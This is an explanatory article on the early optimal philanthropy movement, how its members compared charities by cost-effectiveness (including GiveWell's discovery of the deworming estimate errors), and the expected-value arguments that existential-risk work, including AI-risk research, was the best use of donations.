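# The optimal philanthropy movement and the funding of existential risk reduction

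## The movement, its organisations and existential-risk funding around 2010

Optimal philanthropy means giving to charity so that each dollar does the most expected good. A small network of donors, students and bloggers used the name between about 2009 and 2012 for the movement now mostly known as effective altruism. Its members asked donors to compare charities by results per dollar and give to the best. Some members thought the comparison would favour work against existential risk, the risk of human extinction or another permanent collapse in humanity's prospects. The Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous artificial intelligence, agreed and sought funding from the movement. In early 2011 the institute was running on about half a million dollars a year.

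### What people called it

Two definitions survive from the period. LessWrong Wiki's *Effective altruism*, a reference page on a discussion site about human reasoning and AI, says the approach was "formerly known as optimal philanthropy" and describes it as donating "in a way calculated to do the most good". Michael Anissimov's *Tallinn-Evans $125,000 Singularity Challenge*, posted on the Singularity Institute's blog in December 2010, defines optimal philanthropy more specifically as "maximizing the future expected benefit to humanity per charitable dollar spent". "Future" includes benefits to people not yet born, and "expected" means that a small chance of an enormous benefit counts at its value multiplied by its probability. Anissimov's wording therefore includes the far future from the start, whereas a donor could accept the wiki's wording and fund only malaria nets, though the same page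 goes on to mention existential risk as a possible better buy.

Luke Muehlhauser, who later ran the Singularity Institute, tried to spread the term. Muehlhauser (2011), in *Optimal Philanthropy for Human Beings*, called optimal philanthropy "a new but obvious idea" and thought that telling others about it so early was itself close to an optimal act. Most of the essay is practical psychology. He advised donors to pledge income they had not yet earned, and charities to ask for time before money. In an experiment he cited, people who were first asked for time went on to offer $36.44 on average, against $24.46 from the rest. His example of painless giving was a credit card that sent cash back to the Singularity Institute, but he did not argue in the essay that the institute was an optimal charity.

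A little earlier, the phrase on LessWrong was "efficient charity". Members held an essay contest under that title in November 2010, and the blogger Scott Alexander posted his entry to the site on 24 December, according to *Timeline of effective altruism*. Alexander's *Efficient Charity* (2010) refers readers to the charity evaluator GiveWell and does not mention existential risk.

In March 2012 Jeff Kaufman, a software developer who gave away a large share of his income, listed eight names for the movement, including "smart aid" and "high impact philanthropy". Kaufman (2012), in *A Name for a Movement?*, leaned towards "smart giving" or "effective giving", but neither caught on. The name that did, "effective altruism", came from two young Oxford organisations, Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours, which needed a name to register as a single charity. MacAskill (2014), in *The history of the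 term 'effective altruism'*, recounts the search from old emails. The existing terms mostly referred to charity, while the group wanted a word for people who also tried to do good through their careers. The only one in common use was "do-gooder", which was dismissed in an October 2011 email with "it sucks". That December, seventeen people voted on fifteen names. Three included the word "optimal", such as Optimal Altruism Network, but Centre for Effective Altruism won clearly. MacAskill's post dates the vote to 5 December, while his later chapter *The Definition of Effective Altruism* dates it to 3 December.

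The voters had not meant the name to be public, but it spread, helped by a talk that the philosopher Peter Singer gave in 2013. Kaufman noted in February 2013 that the community had settled on it, and by August GiveWell (2013) was using "effective altruists" on its blog. Readers later found older uses, one by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2007 and one on a wiki page from January 2003. The change from "philanthropy" to "altruism" widened the subject, since someone worried about extinction could now contribute by changing jobs, without donating money.

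### Existential and global catastrophic risk

The term "existential risk" was also used inconsistently. Open Philanthropy's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2014), a brief investigation from when the grantmaker was still part of GiveWell, draws on interviews with Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute and Carl Shulman of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Baum distinguished two uses of the term. Some people mean a threat that could kill every human being. Others, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom, also include any event that could greatly diminish what humanity and its descendants go on to accomplish, even if civilisation survives in a permanently crippled state.

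"Global catastrophic risk" is a broader term than "existential risk", and its scope varies between speakers. Shulman said that some people apply it to financial crises, while others reserve it for threats that could kill a large portion of humanity or disrupt industrial civilisation. Baum's borderline case was the Second World War, which did immense damage but, on an astronomical view of history, changed humanity's long-term development little. A pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's people would be a global catastrophe on almost any definition, but it would be an existential one only if humanity never recovered.

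The difference affected what people chose to study. When staff of the two organisations met in January 2014, Muehlhauser told Holden Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-founder, that GiveWell's first investigations concerned catastrophic risks that "knowably don't matter", judged by where most of the value lies. Open Philanthropy's *Conversation on existential risk* (2014) also records Karnofsky's reply that about half of all his short investigations were on global catastrophic risks and that he would soon have covered all of those risks. Both men took catastrophe seriously but disagreed about which catastrophes deserved the work.

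### Five organisations

Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld left the hedge fund Bridgewater to found GiveWell, which investigates charities and recommends the few with the best evidence of results. It began as a part-time project in 2006. Full-time research started in the autumn of 2007, when GiveWell sent $25,000 to PSI, a health charity, under the heading "Saving Lives in Africa". In principle GiveWell was not limited to global poverty, but most of its top recommendations were health programmes in poor countries. It began to look at causes where evidence was harder to find only in 2011, through a side project called GiveWell Labs.

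Toby Ord and William MacAskill launched Giving What We Can in Oxford in 2009 to bring together people who would give away a substantial part of their income, typically 10 percent. Ord's promise to give away everything he earned above $18,000 a year attracted press attention. In their introduction to Carey's *The Effective Altruism Handbook* (2015), Singer and MacAskill describe the organisation's aim as supporting whichever causes do the most good, which would leave room for existential risk. But they wrote this six years after the launch, so it is weak evidence of how members understood their promise in 2009. When Kaufman spoke in 2012 about what a member's 10 percent could achieve, he had GiveWell's charities in mind.

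80,000 Hours, named after the number of hours in a working life, advises people on careers that do good. MacAskill and Benjamin Todd soft-launched it in February 2011, at first as High Impact Careers, and it was not limited to poverty. In November 2012, MacAskill posted *Giving What We Can, 80,000 Hours, and Meta-Charity* on LessWrong, presenting the two Oxford organisations as charities that might do more good by directing other people's resources than by spending their own.

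Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute in 2000. It focused on AI more capable than people, and in the long term it wanted a "friendly" version to be built before a dangerous one. It never worked on global poverty. It did research on decision theory, and ran a yearly conference, the Singularity Summit, and a programme for visiting fellows. According to MIRI's *Transparency and Financials*, it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in February 2013.

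The Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom had led at the University of Oxford since 2005, was the academic member of the group. It studied many kinds of existential risk, including AI, and did not work on poverty relief. In 2013 it had the equivalent of about twelve full-time staff.

### Where the two circles met

The Singularity Institute also founded LessWrong, in 2009, and that is where charity evaluators' readers and people worried about extinction ran into each other most often. Singer and MacAskill name the site's users, GiveWell's donors and Singer's own followers as the groups whose interest made the early community grow. (They date the LessWrong discussions to 2006, before the site existed; some of its early essays first appeared on another blog, Overcoming Bias.)

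Readers of GiveWell's blog were arguing about existential risk in its comments by August 2010. One of them, Ian Turner, asked what would happen if a charity trying to prevent the end of life caused it, and another recommended a set of LessWrong essays. The following February, LessWrong users discussed GiveWell in a thread called *Is GiveWell.org the best charity (excluding SIAI)?* The title excluded SIAI, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, presumably to keep the discussion from turning to the institute, but it did so anyway. A participant who wanted to support the institute said he was not convinced that it offered the best value "in a dollars-per-life sense". In reply, another user asked whether he had the same doubts about all existential-risk charities and suggested the Future of Humanity Institute as an alternative.

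Meetings followed, including an "optimal philanthropy meetup" in Boston in July 2012 and one online that October. Giles Edkins, a LessWrong member from Toronto, took minutes of the online meeting. His *Notes from Online Optimal Philanthropy Meetup* (2012) lists eight people, a fair cross-section of those involved. They included a high-school maths teacher who gave away half his income and led a Giving What We Can chapter, a philosophy doctoral student, an Ohio undergraduate who gave 10 percent of what he called a meager income, and a Berkeley mathematician who was "confused" about whether to favour existential risk or malaria nets.

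They discussed that choice at length. Nick Beckstead, the philosophy student, laid out the argument for existential risk. Edkins wondered how anyone could know that the organisations had any effect, or were not making matters worse. Raymond Arnold thought the Singularity Institute was improving under Muehlhauser but was not yet willing to donate. Kaufman said that even if the institute were well run, he would be unsure that it beat something easy to measure, such as the Against Malaria Foundation. They had given up an evening to discuss optimal giving and already knew the case for existential risk, so their reluctance suggests that familiarity with the argument was not enough to persuade people to donate.

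### The appeals and the budgets

The Singularity Institute published a fundraising appeal in December 2010, before the discussion had settled. The appeal began with an offer from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and Edwin Evans, a software executive, to match every gift until 20 January 2011, up to $125,000. In the next paragraph, the institute asked whether readers were "interested in optimal philanthropy", then moved directly from Anissimov's definition to the possibility of an "intelligence explosion", in which intelligent machines design still more intelligent successors.

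A second appeal in the summer of 2011 offered the same sum, this time from about twenty backers. *The $125,000 Summer Singularity Challenge* (2011) listed the institute's plans for the coming year, including publishing "well-researched documents making the case for existential risk reduction as optimal philanthropy". The institute was therefore asking optimal philanthropists for money before it had published a full case for them. A reader of Muehlhauser's July essay asked a related question, whether promoting optimal philanthropy would reduce existential risk more than working on the risk directly, and thought either was possible. The person who replied was co-writing a journal article and a pamphlet on existential risk as the best philanthropic venture.

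Some LessWrong readers gave a great deal relative to their means. During the summer appeal, one reported sending $5,100, the whole balance of a bank account, and having donated 26 percent of the previous year's gross income. Another gave £300, a tenth of the pay from a summer internship. The $5,100 gift alone used up 4 percent of the matching fund.

Most of the money came from far fewer people. *SIAI* (2011), a LessWrong reader's review of the institute's tax filings, found that the institute relied heavily on a handful of large donors. The reader had expected a broad base of small ones. Three gifts brought in $323,000 in 2007. In 2009 the institute reported the theft of $118,803, nearly a fifth of that year's gross receipts of $631,794. The main donors of the period were PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel, Tallinn, Evans, Brian Cartmell and Robert Zahra.

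Karnofsky interviewed the institute's staff in February 2011, and his notes give the clearest account of its finances. The staff told Karnofsky (2011) that the institute spent about $500,000 a year and had taken in between $500,000 and $700,000 over the previous twelve months, including $250,000 from Thiel. Yudkowsky earned about $80,000, and several fellows worked for room and board. Only weeks after the Tallinn-Evans match had closed, the staff said they had no immediate plans to use substantially more money to expand their activities, though a project to build friendly AI might one day cost several million dollars a year. Karnofsky, who also had doubts about the institute's work, concluded that it was not yet asking GiveWell to recommend it to new donors. The tax review found that the institute's reserves would not cover a year's spending, so larger reserves would have been useful even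 without new projects.

Estimates of the field's size often start from a figure of $1.1 million a year for both the Singularity Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute. That figure comes from Open Philanthropy's investigation of February 2014, which took the Oxford number from the conversation with Shulman in September 2013 and the other from the Singularity Institute's tax return for 2012. In 2010 the Singularity Institute was roughly half as big. Unlike the Singularity Institute, the Future of Humanity Institute relied mainly on grants and on support from the university's James Martin School, with some private donations. Shulman said that the grants often pulled its research towards the funders' interests, so unrestricted gifts from individuals would have been worth more to it than their size suggests.

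These were the two largest groups working on global catastrophic risk as a whole. All such groups combined had budgets of a few million dollars a year. One of the smaller ones, a Cambridge centre, had a single employee, whom it shared with Oxford. The Skoll Global Threats Fund, a foundation with wider interests, made roughly $10 million in grants in 2011, mostly for climate change.

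## How donors were asked to compare charities

Optimal philanthropists compared charities by choosing a measure of good, estimating how much of it one more dollar would produce at each charity, and ranking the charities within a cause and then across causes. They then gave to the highest-ranked one. Scott Alexander likened this to buying supplies for an Arctic expedition on a tight budget, where buying a digital camera can mean going without a parka. His example was a British appeal that raised £550,000 from eleven thousand people to keep a painting, the *Blue Rigi*, in a UK museum. In *Efficient Charity* he estimated that the same money, spent on sanitation in African villages, would have saved about 1,200 lives. He thought most of the donors would have agreed that the lives mattered more, but they had not seen the appeal as a choice between the two.

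### A common unit

If two charities both prevent deaths from malaria, a donor can compare them by cost per death prevented. A charity that restores sight and one that prevents AIDS share no such obvious measure. In *The Moral Imperative toward Cost-Effectiveness in Global Health*, Ord (2013) made such comparisons using the disability-adjusted life year (DALY), the standard unit in global health.

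One disability-adjusted life year (DALY) is one year of healthy life lost. The DALYs a condition causes one person are the years by which it shortens their life, plus the years they live with it multiplied by a weight for its severity. Death has a weight of 1, so years lost to early death count in full. In Ord's illustration, a person dies five years early after ten years of deafness, which has a weight of 0.333. The loss is 5 + (10 × 0.333), or 8.33 DALYs. A health charity's cost-effectiveness is the number of DALYs it averts per thousand dollars.

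Ord conceded that the unit is rough, because reasonable people disagree about the weights and about whether a healthy year counts for less if it comes later or at a different age. He thought these choices could change a result by as much as a factor of two, but argued that this was small compared with the differences between health programmes, which are often a factor of a hundred or more.

The DALY also covers only health. Alexander asked how a donor should rank three charities that, for every $100, raise forty children's marks by a grade, prevent one fatal case of tuberculosis, or save twenty acres of rainforest. He left the answer to the donor's values but did not think the donor should refuse to choose.

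### How much charities differ

Ord began by comparing two ways to spend money on blindness. Training a guide dog and its recipient in the United States costs about $40,000. Surgery to reverse the effects of trachoma, an eye infection, costs less than $20 per patient cured in Africa, so the same money would cure more than 2,000 people. Ord admitted that the comparison was unrealistic for health officials, whose budgets rarely cover both places, but private donors can give to either.

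In his next example, he compared five ways of spending money on HIV and AIDS, using *Disease Control Priorities in Developing Countries* (DCP2), a 2006 compendium of cost-effectiveness estimates. Surgery for Kaposi's sarcoma, a cancer associated with AIDS, did the least good per dollar. Antiretroviral drugs did about 50 times as much good as the surgery, and preventing transmission from mother to child did five times as much as the drugs. Distributing condoms did more still, and educating high-risk groups such as sex workers did the most, at 1,400 times as much as the surgery.

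The 108 interventions in the compendium averted between 0.02 and 300 DALYs per $1,000, with a median of 5. A $10,000 gift therefore averts 50 DALYs at the median and 3,000 at the top of the range. If each case were as severe as that of Ord's deaf patient, the gift would prevent six cases at the median and 360 at the top. At the bottom, it would give one person about ten weeks of healthy life.

Ord warned that these were estimates and that the true spread might be narrower. He calculated that even if the best interventions were ten times worse than they looked and the worst ten times better, they would still differ by a factor of 150.

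### Why low overheads were not enough

Many donors judged charities by the overhead ratio, which compares spending on administration and fundraising with spending on programmes. Jonah Sinick, a GiveWell volunteer, criticised this practice in *Efficient Charity*, a LessWrong essay of December 2010. His example was the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to children with life-threatening illnesses. It spent 76 percent of its revenue on programmes, and Charity Navigator, a rating service, gave it the highest rating. In 2009 it granted 13,471 wishes at an average cost of $15,134, and two fifths of them were trips to Walt Disney World.

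Sinick compared this with VillageReach, which improved the supply of vaccines in Mozambique and, by GiveWell's estimate, had saved an infant's life for every $545. At that rate, the cost of one wish would save 27 infants. He added that even if VillageReach's managers embezzled 95 percent of its budget, VillageReach would still do far more good per dollar than Make-A-Wish. The figures support this claim, since saving a life would then cost $10,900, still less than a wish.

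Pressure to keep overheads low could also do harm, because charities skimped on administration that would have made their programmes work better. In December 2009, Charity Navigator itself joined GiveWell and four other groups in calling overhead ratios "useless for evaluating a nonprofit's impact".

### What the next dollar does

Sinick's $545 was an average over a finished pilot project. Such an average can mislead donors, who need to know how much good a charity will do with additional money. The eradication of smallpox, Ord's most impressive example, cost less than $15 for each life saved, but it is complete, so new donations cannot fund it. *Room for more funding*, a reference page on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains more generally that past averages overstate the effect of new money where returns diminish.

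In December 2009, GiveWell pointed out in *An essential question that no one is asking charities* that a donation might not fund the work a charity is known for. It gave the example of Smile Train, which paid doctors to repair cleft lips but seemed to have "more money than doctors" and spent over half its funds on other activities. The Aravind Eye Care System in India performed cheap, excellent surgery and paid for free operations by charging other patients. Its managers told GiveWell that the surgery needed no donations, so a gift would pay for something else, such as spectacles.

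Earmarking a gift for a programme does not guarantee that the programme will grow. A charity that receives $1,000 for surgery can move $1,000 of its unrestricted money out of surgery, leaving the number of operations the same. GiveWell instead asked charities what they would do at several levels of funding, then later checked whether they had done it. The answers went out of date quickly. Sinick wrote in December 2010 that VillageReach had raised only a fifth to a quarter of the $1.5 million it needed to expand at full speed, but by early 2011 its short-term need had been met.

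The same question helped GiveWell rank its two top charities in late 2011. The Schistosomiasis Control Initiative, which treated children for parasitic worms, was about as cost-effective as the Against Malaria Foundation, which provided bed nets. But some of the Initiative's extra money would go to Mozambique, where children already due for treatment every other year would be treated every year instead. GiveWell had little evidence on what the additional doses would achieve, and it ranked the Against Malaria Foundation first.

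In *6 tips for giving like a pro*, from the same period, GiveWell advised donors to ask charities how they would use additional funding. In a companion post, it told donors to ignore matching offers, because the large donor behind the offer would usually have given the money anyway. On this advice, readers of the Singularity Institute's matched appeals should have ignored the match and asked, as Karnofsky did, what the institute would do with more money.

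### One charity, and a separate budget for satisfaction

Small donors were supposed to give all their donations to the best charity they found. The economist Steven Landsburg (1997) made this case in *Giving your all*, long before the movement existed. He considered a donor choosing between CARE, which fights hunger, and the American Cancer Society. A donor who gives the first $100 to CARE has judged it the better cause. That gift is too small to noticeably reduce world hunger, so the same judgement applies to the next $100.

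*On not diversifying charity*, a LessWrong post, puts the argument mathematically. Suppose an extra dollar does *a* units of good at one charity and *b* units at another. Someone with *D* dollars who gives *x* to the first charity and the rest to the second does about *ax* + *b*(*D* − *x*) units of good. If *a* is larger than *b*, every dollar moved to the first charity raises the total, so the best choice is to give it everything (*x* = *D*). The formula holds only while the gift is too small to change *a* and *b*. Econlib (2008), an economics site, similarly said that only someone both extremely wealthy and extremely generous could give enough to make the most important cause the second most important.

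Uncertainty about which charity is best does not change the result for a donor who wants only the highest expected total, because *a* and *b* are already averages over the possibilities. A donor who wants to be certain of doing some good has a reason to split the money, but splitting it lowers the expected benefit. *Philanthropic diversification*, another Effective Altruism Forum reference page, makes exceptions for very large gifts and very small charities. Peter Thiel's gift to the Singularity Institute was large enough to qualify. GiveWell, which influenced many donors at once, also wanted substantial sums to reach both its top charities so that it could learn from each.

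All this leaves little room for the pleasure of giving. *Purchase fuzzies and utilons separately* distinguishes "fuzzies", the warm feelings that come from helping, from "utilons", units of actual good. Yudkowsky noticed that telling a neighbour about an open car trunk and being thanked was enough to make him feel he had done his good deed for the day. He advised people to get that feeling from small personal kindnesses and to choose their main charity on results alone, since an act meant to provide both would provide neither well. Alexander made a similar point about a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and takes an hour off to pick up litter on a beach. The lawyer may do it for the sunshine, but if he wants a clean beach, he should work that hour and pay other people to clean for a hundred hours.

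### The deworming error

The method depends on the estimates being roughly right. Eighteen months before Ord published his ranges, GiveWell had found that one of the most attractive figures in DCP2 was badly wrong. DCP2 estimated that treating children for soil-transmitted worms averted a DALY for $3.41, which made it the second most cost-effective intervention listed, after hygiene promotion. GiveWell and Giving What We Can had both used this figure. GiveWell's *Errors in DCP2 cost-effectiveness estimate for deworming*, published in September 2011 after months of correspondence with six scholars, lists five mistakes in the spreadsheet behind the estimate.

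Nearly all the benefit in the spreadsheet came from curing one symptom, a cognitive impairment due to roundworm. The spreadsheet put the rate of this impairment among Latin American schoolchildren at about 22 percent, when the correct figure was about 0.23 percent. Its author had used the number of children at risk instead of the number affected, which multiplied the cases by twenty. A figure for a million schoolchildren had also been applied to a group of about 209,000, which multiplied the cases by nearly five again. The severity weight should have been 0.024, but two entries in the official list had been swapped, so the spreadsheet used 0.463, not far below the weight for blindness. The other two mistakes concerned whipworm.

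GiveWell then tried several versions of the estimate. The last column below converts each into the effect of a $10,000 gift.

| Deworming estimate | Cost per DALY averted | DALYs averted by $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| As published | $3.41 | about 2,930 |
| Errors corrected | $326.43 | 31 |
| Errors corrected, long-term effects added | $138.28 | 72 |
| Sinick's independent estimate | $82.54 | 121 |
| GiveWell's best guess for deworming in general | $30 to $80 | 125 to 333 |

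The correction moved the deworming treatment from the top of Ord's range to below its median. Ord's safety margin allowed for the best interventions to be ten times worse than they looked, but this one was nearly a hundred times worse. Hygiene promotion still stood at the top of his range, and nobody had shown that figure to be wrong. But GiveWell had not checked it, and the deworming estimates were the only ones in the compendium that it had been able to examine in depth. A year earlier, GiveWell had learned that a misplaced decimal point in another of the deworming estimates made treatment for schistosomiasis, a different worm disease, look a hundred times cheaper than it was.

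GiveWell concluded that it should put little weight on published estimates whose calculations it could not check. It would still use cost-effectiveness figures to pick out candidates, but they would play a small part in choosing between top charities. GiveWell's *Some considerations against more investment in cost-effectiveness estimates* followed in November. GiveWell still wanted the most good per dollar, but doubted that better spreadsheets were the way to find it. A calculation simple enough for a worm specialist to check leaves out too much, and adding the missing detail makes it too complicated for the specialist to follow. It preferred to look for strong evidence that a programme worked. (Karnofsky had a separate, statistical objection to taking such figures literally.)

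Some of the movement's philosophers thought this went too far. Nick Beckstead, commenting on the September post, said he was 90 percent confident that another highly rated DCP2 figure would not be wrong by a factor of 100 because of simple calculation errors. Before the discovery he might have said 97 percent. William MacAskill, then called Will Crouch, agreed that DCP2 had lost its authority, but argued that if a few months of checking could improve an estimate so much, donors should pay for more of it. Carl Shulman pointed out that the project's main grant, $3.5 million, was tiny compared with the billions spent on aid.

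Beckstead's position is reasonable for a donor choosing between an intervention near the top of the list and one near the bottom, because even a poor estimate carries some information. It helps less with picking the single best one. GiveWell noted in reply that the most extreme estimates are also the most likely to contain extreme errors, so a donor who always chooses the intervention with the highest estimate will tend to choose ones whose estimates are mistaken.

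GiveWell published its own spreadsheets, and outsiders found problems in them. A reader who worked through them for GiveWell's blog in January 2013 found a couple of smaller errors. He also realised that the case for deworming now rested on higher earnings in adulthood, and thought that by this measure deworming was not obviously better than giving poor families cash. Years later, the Happier Lives Institute's *Deworming and decay* questioned GiveWell's assumption that those earnings gains last for 40 years without declining. The assumption conflicted with data from the main study GiveWell relied on.

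### Causes outside poverty and health

The four steps are not specific to poverty or health, but the organisations had limited themselves to those causes, partly because that was where the data were. At the end of 2010, according to Sinick, Giving What We Can's members were still pledging to support groups that "fight poverty in developing countries". GiveWell advised donors to be open-minded about causes, but its examples were familiar, such as giving abroad instead of at home. Alexander went further and insisted that donors ask how bed nets compared with research that might cure malaria, or with a new supercomputer that might speed up all medical research, though he had no answer himself.

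One reader of Sinick's essay asked why anyone should treat a few very poor people when the same money could support public goods that reach everybody, such as Wikipedia. Another agreed that such goods were probably more effective but said they were "really hard to analyze", giving existential risk mitigation as an example. On this view, vaccines were "a nice simple case to get people started on". Sinick replied that he was not committed to any particular cause and could easily imagine public goods being much more cost-effective. He favoured VillageReach partly because rewarding a proven charity would encourage others to prove themselves.

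Applying the method to extinction would require a different kind of estimate, because no charity can measure its results by counting the extinctions it has prevented. A donor would have to multiply the value of humanity's survival by a small change in the probability of that survival. In November 2011 Beckstead told GiveWell that its objections to refining existing estimates were no reason to avoid making first estimates in areas that had none, such as medical research, lobbying and existential risk, and GiveWell agreed.

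## Why the comparison was said to favour existential risk

Supporters of existential-risk work argued that extinction would kill everyone alive and prevent all later generations from existing, that money could make it less likely, and that donors spent so little on it that an extra dollar would achieve a lot. If they were right, even a tiny reduction in the probability of extinction would be very valuable, and donors who wanted to do the most expected good should fund this work.

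### What extinction would destroy

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many people could live if humanity settled the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. He assumed that it has 10¹³ stars, that each could power 10⁴² computer operations a second, and that a human brain performs about 10¹⁷. That would be enough to run 10³⁸ simulated minds at a time. On these assumptions, each century of delay means the loss of about 10³⁸ potential lives, or 10²⁹ a second. For readers who doubt that a computer could house a person, he also made an estimate based on ten billion biological humans around each star, which still gives a loss of more than 10¹³ potential lives a second.

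Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of ten million years wastes at most 1 percent of the available time. Raising the chance of ever reaching them by one percentage point is worth more than avoiding that delay. He advised anyone who wants to maximise total welfare to minimise existential risk.

In a later paper, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom gave an estimate that doesn't depend on space travel or simulated minds. If a billion people at a time live on Earth for the billion years it may stay habitable, and each lives a century, there will be 10¹⁶ future lives. Lowering extinction risk by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, would then be worth a hundred million lives.

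The same paper gives a figure of 10⁵² lives for a future with simulated minds. Bostrom gave this figure a 1 percent chance of being correct and calculated that cutting existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would be worth a hundred billion times a billion lives, or 10²⁰. A reader who posted *Help me understand this expected value calculation* could not reproduce the result. The inputs multiply to 10³⁰, so Bostrom had understated his case by a factor of ten billion. Correcting the error does not change his conclusion, though an error of that size would ruin an estimate for bed nets.

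Beckstead, Singer and Wage made the point without using very large numbers. They argued that if humanity had died out in the distant past, the worst part would have been the loss of everyone who has lived since and everything they achieved. They thought the same would be true of extinction now, since civilisation is only a few thousand years old.

### What money could do about it

Some people who study extinction think it quite likely. Participants at an Oxford conference in 2008 gave a median estimate of 19 percent for extinction by 2100, and Ord later put the chance of an existential catastrophe by then at one in six. In GiveWell's *A Conversation with Carl Shulman on September 25, 2013* (2013), Shulman warned of a selection effect in such numbers, because people who believe the risks are large are more likely to write about them. A donor needs to know how far a given sum would lower the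 risk, which these estimates don't show.

The risk estimates are firmest for asteroids, because scientists know roughly how often large ones hit the Earth. An impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs happens about once in a hundred million years, a one-in-a-million chance per century. In *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, Matheny (2007) priced a hypothetical plan to detect and deflect asteroids at $20 billion and assumed it would halve the risk for a century. If humanity would otherwise survive for 1.6 million years with a population of ten billion, the plan would save eight billion years of life in expectation, at $2.50 per year of life.

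Actual asteroid surveys were much cheaper. *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, a LessWrong essay, puts the cost of ruling out an imminent impact of this size at about $100 million. That comes to $10,000 for each existing life saved in expectation, compared with roughly $1,000 for international aid at the time. The surveys would be as cost-effective as aid if a donor valued humanity's entire future ten times as much as the lives of everyone now living.

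Asteroid detection later became much less cost-effective. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill estimated that detection in the 1980s and 1990s cost fourteen cents per life saved, counting future lives. In 2021, Newberry extended Matheny's work in *How cost effective are efforts to detect near Earth Objects* and estimated that spending $1.2 billion to find every remaining asteroid more than ten kilometres across would lower the chance of extinction over the next century by only one in 300 billion.

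More remains to be done about other risks, but the effect of spending on them is harder to estimate. Greaves and MacAskill calculated that spending $250 billion on health systems to guard against pandemics would lower the century's extinction risk by about one in 2.2 million. Shulman noted that governments already spend billions on nuclear weapons policy, and that a badly chosen policy could make war more likely. He thought AI posed the largest existential risk because the effects of a nuclear winter would fade and let survivors recover, whereas a dangerous AI would grow more capable over time.

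The most striking estimate of what a donation could do also concerned AI. Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute closed its 2009 Summit with a back-of-the-envelope calculation. According to The New Atlantis (2009), a journal whose blog covered the event, she put the risk from AI at 7 percent and the number of lives affected at about 7 billion. In the comments on a fundraising appeal from the Singularity Institute (2011), a reader quoted her result from a transcript as "something like 800 lives", all of people already born, for every $100 of funding.

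Seven percent of seven billion is 490 million, so at eight lives per dollar, about $61 million would remove the whole danger if returns never fell. Peter Wildeford, another reader of the appeal, wrote that if the figure was true he would give his money to the institute. Someone else replied that a rough calculation with a result like that was probably wrong. Salamon had told her audience not to trust the number too much, though she also said the bargain seemed robust. She later withdrew the second claim and lowered her estimate, though she still thought it was high.

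The remaining premise was that existential risk reduction was neglected. In 2013 Shulman knew of no major philanthropist who gave in this area out of heavy concern for future generations. *Cost-effectiveness of charities including existential risks* (Recumbent, 2011) had already included neglect in a formula. Recumbent, a pseudonymous member of a utilitarian web forum, had spent seven years looking for the most important cause and built a spreadsheet to compare the candidates. For disasters with little direct evidence, the spreadsheet multiplied the expected damage by a constant and divided by the amount of work already being done, so doubling the work halved the estimated value of the next dollar.

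AI, runaway nanotechnology, extinction-level asteroids and physics experiments gone wrong ranked far above everything else. Dividing by the square root of existing effort instead changed the results by only a couple of orders of magnitude, and Recumbent thought the ranking could hold despite errors of up to ten orders of magnitude. Taken literally, the numbers implied that the world should spend more than its entire economy on these problems, though Recumbent expected returns to fall long before that. A forum member called rehoot thought some of the probabilities seemed arbitrary or inaccurate, and did not believe the ratio for one of the physics disasters.

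The formula's weakness is the constant, which Recumbent had to carry over from better-understood problems. A cause may be neglected because donors have overlooked it, or because nobody knows how to make progress on it. Only in the first case does a small existing budget mean that the next dollar will do a lot. (The field's budget has also grown a great deal since 2011, which lowers the advantage even on Recumbent's rule.)

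### A hypothetical gift of $10 million

Suppose that $10 million lowers the risk of extinction by one in a million. With 8 billion people alive, the gift saves 8,000 lives in expectation, at $1,250 each. In the 2020s, GiveWell has mostly estimated that its top charities save a life for between about $3,000 and $5,500. At $5,000 per life, the same gift would save 2,000 people. The existential-risk project therefore saves four times as many lives in expectation, even without counting future people, and it would still save more if it lowered the risk by anything more than one in four million.

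The gap becomes enormous with Bostrom's estimate of 10¹⁶ future lives. One millionth of 10¹⁶ is ten billion lives, so the cost per life falls to a tenth of a cent. The table applies the same two calculations to the published estimates.

| Project | Cost | Cut in extinction risk | Cost per life, people alive now | Cost per life, with 10¹⁶ future lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical gift | $10 million | 1 in 1 million | $1,250 | $0.001 |
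| Matheny's asteroid plan | $20 billion | 1 in 2 million | $5 million | $4 |
| Pandemic defence (Greaves and MacAskill) | $250 billion | 1 in 2.2 million | $69 million | $55 |
| Finding the last large asteroids (Newberry) | $1.2 billion | 1 in 300 billion | $45 billion | $36,000 |

The hypothetical gift costs about 55,000 times less per unit of risk reduction than the pandemic programme, so the fact that it outperforms bed nets is not evidence that such projects exist. Matheny's plan and pandemic defence are far less cost-effective than bed nets if only people alive now count, but far more cost-effective if future people count in full. Spending on the last asteroids is less cost-effective than bed nets in both cases, because it reduces the risk too little for even 10¹⁶ lives to make up the difference.

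How many lives to include in the calculation is itself a moral question. Karnofsky, in *Debating myself on whether “extra lives lived” are as good*, listed some candidates: 8 billion for people alive today, 80 billion for the next ten generations, or 625 quadrillion for everyone who could ever be born. The middle figure brings the hypothetical gift to $125 per life. In a conversation with Karnofsky, Yudkowsky denied that causing a life to exist was as good as saving one, but he thought the difference was less than a factor of ten. Valuing future lives at a tenth of present ones would raise the pandemic programme's cost from $55 to $550, still well below that of bed nets. A donor would have to value future lives at almost nothing, or expect far fewer of them, to reverse the result.

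### If only people alive today count

Some moral philosophers see no value in creating future lives. On the "total" view that Bostrom first assumed, creating someone who will live fifty happy years is as good as giving fifty more happy years to someone who already exists. Philosophers who hold person-affecting views reject this. They think that an act is good only if it is good for somebody, and that a person who is never born misses nothing.

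Counting "definite" future people, those who will exist whatever anyone does, adds less than one might expect. Bostrom pointed out in a footnote that any action with a large effect on the future also changes who meets whom and when they conceive, so different people are born. What a donor does today therefore makes almost no particular future person better or worse off. Beckstead and his co-authors mentioned one loss that still matters even if only present and definite future people count, since people alive now may want children and grandchildren.

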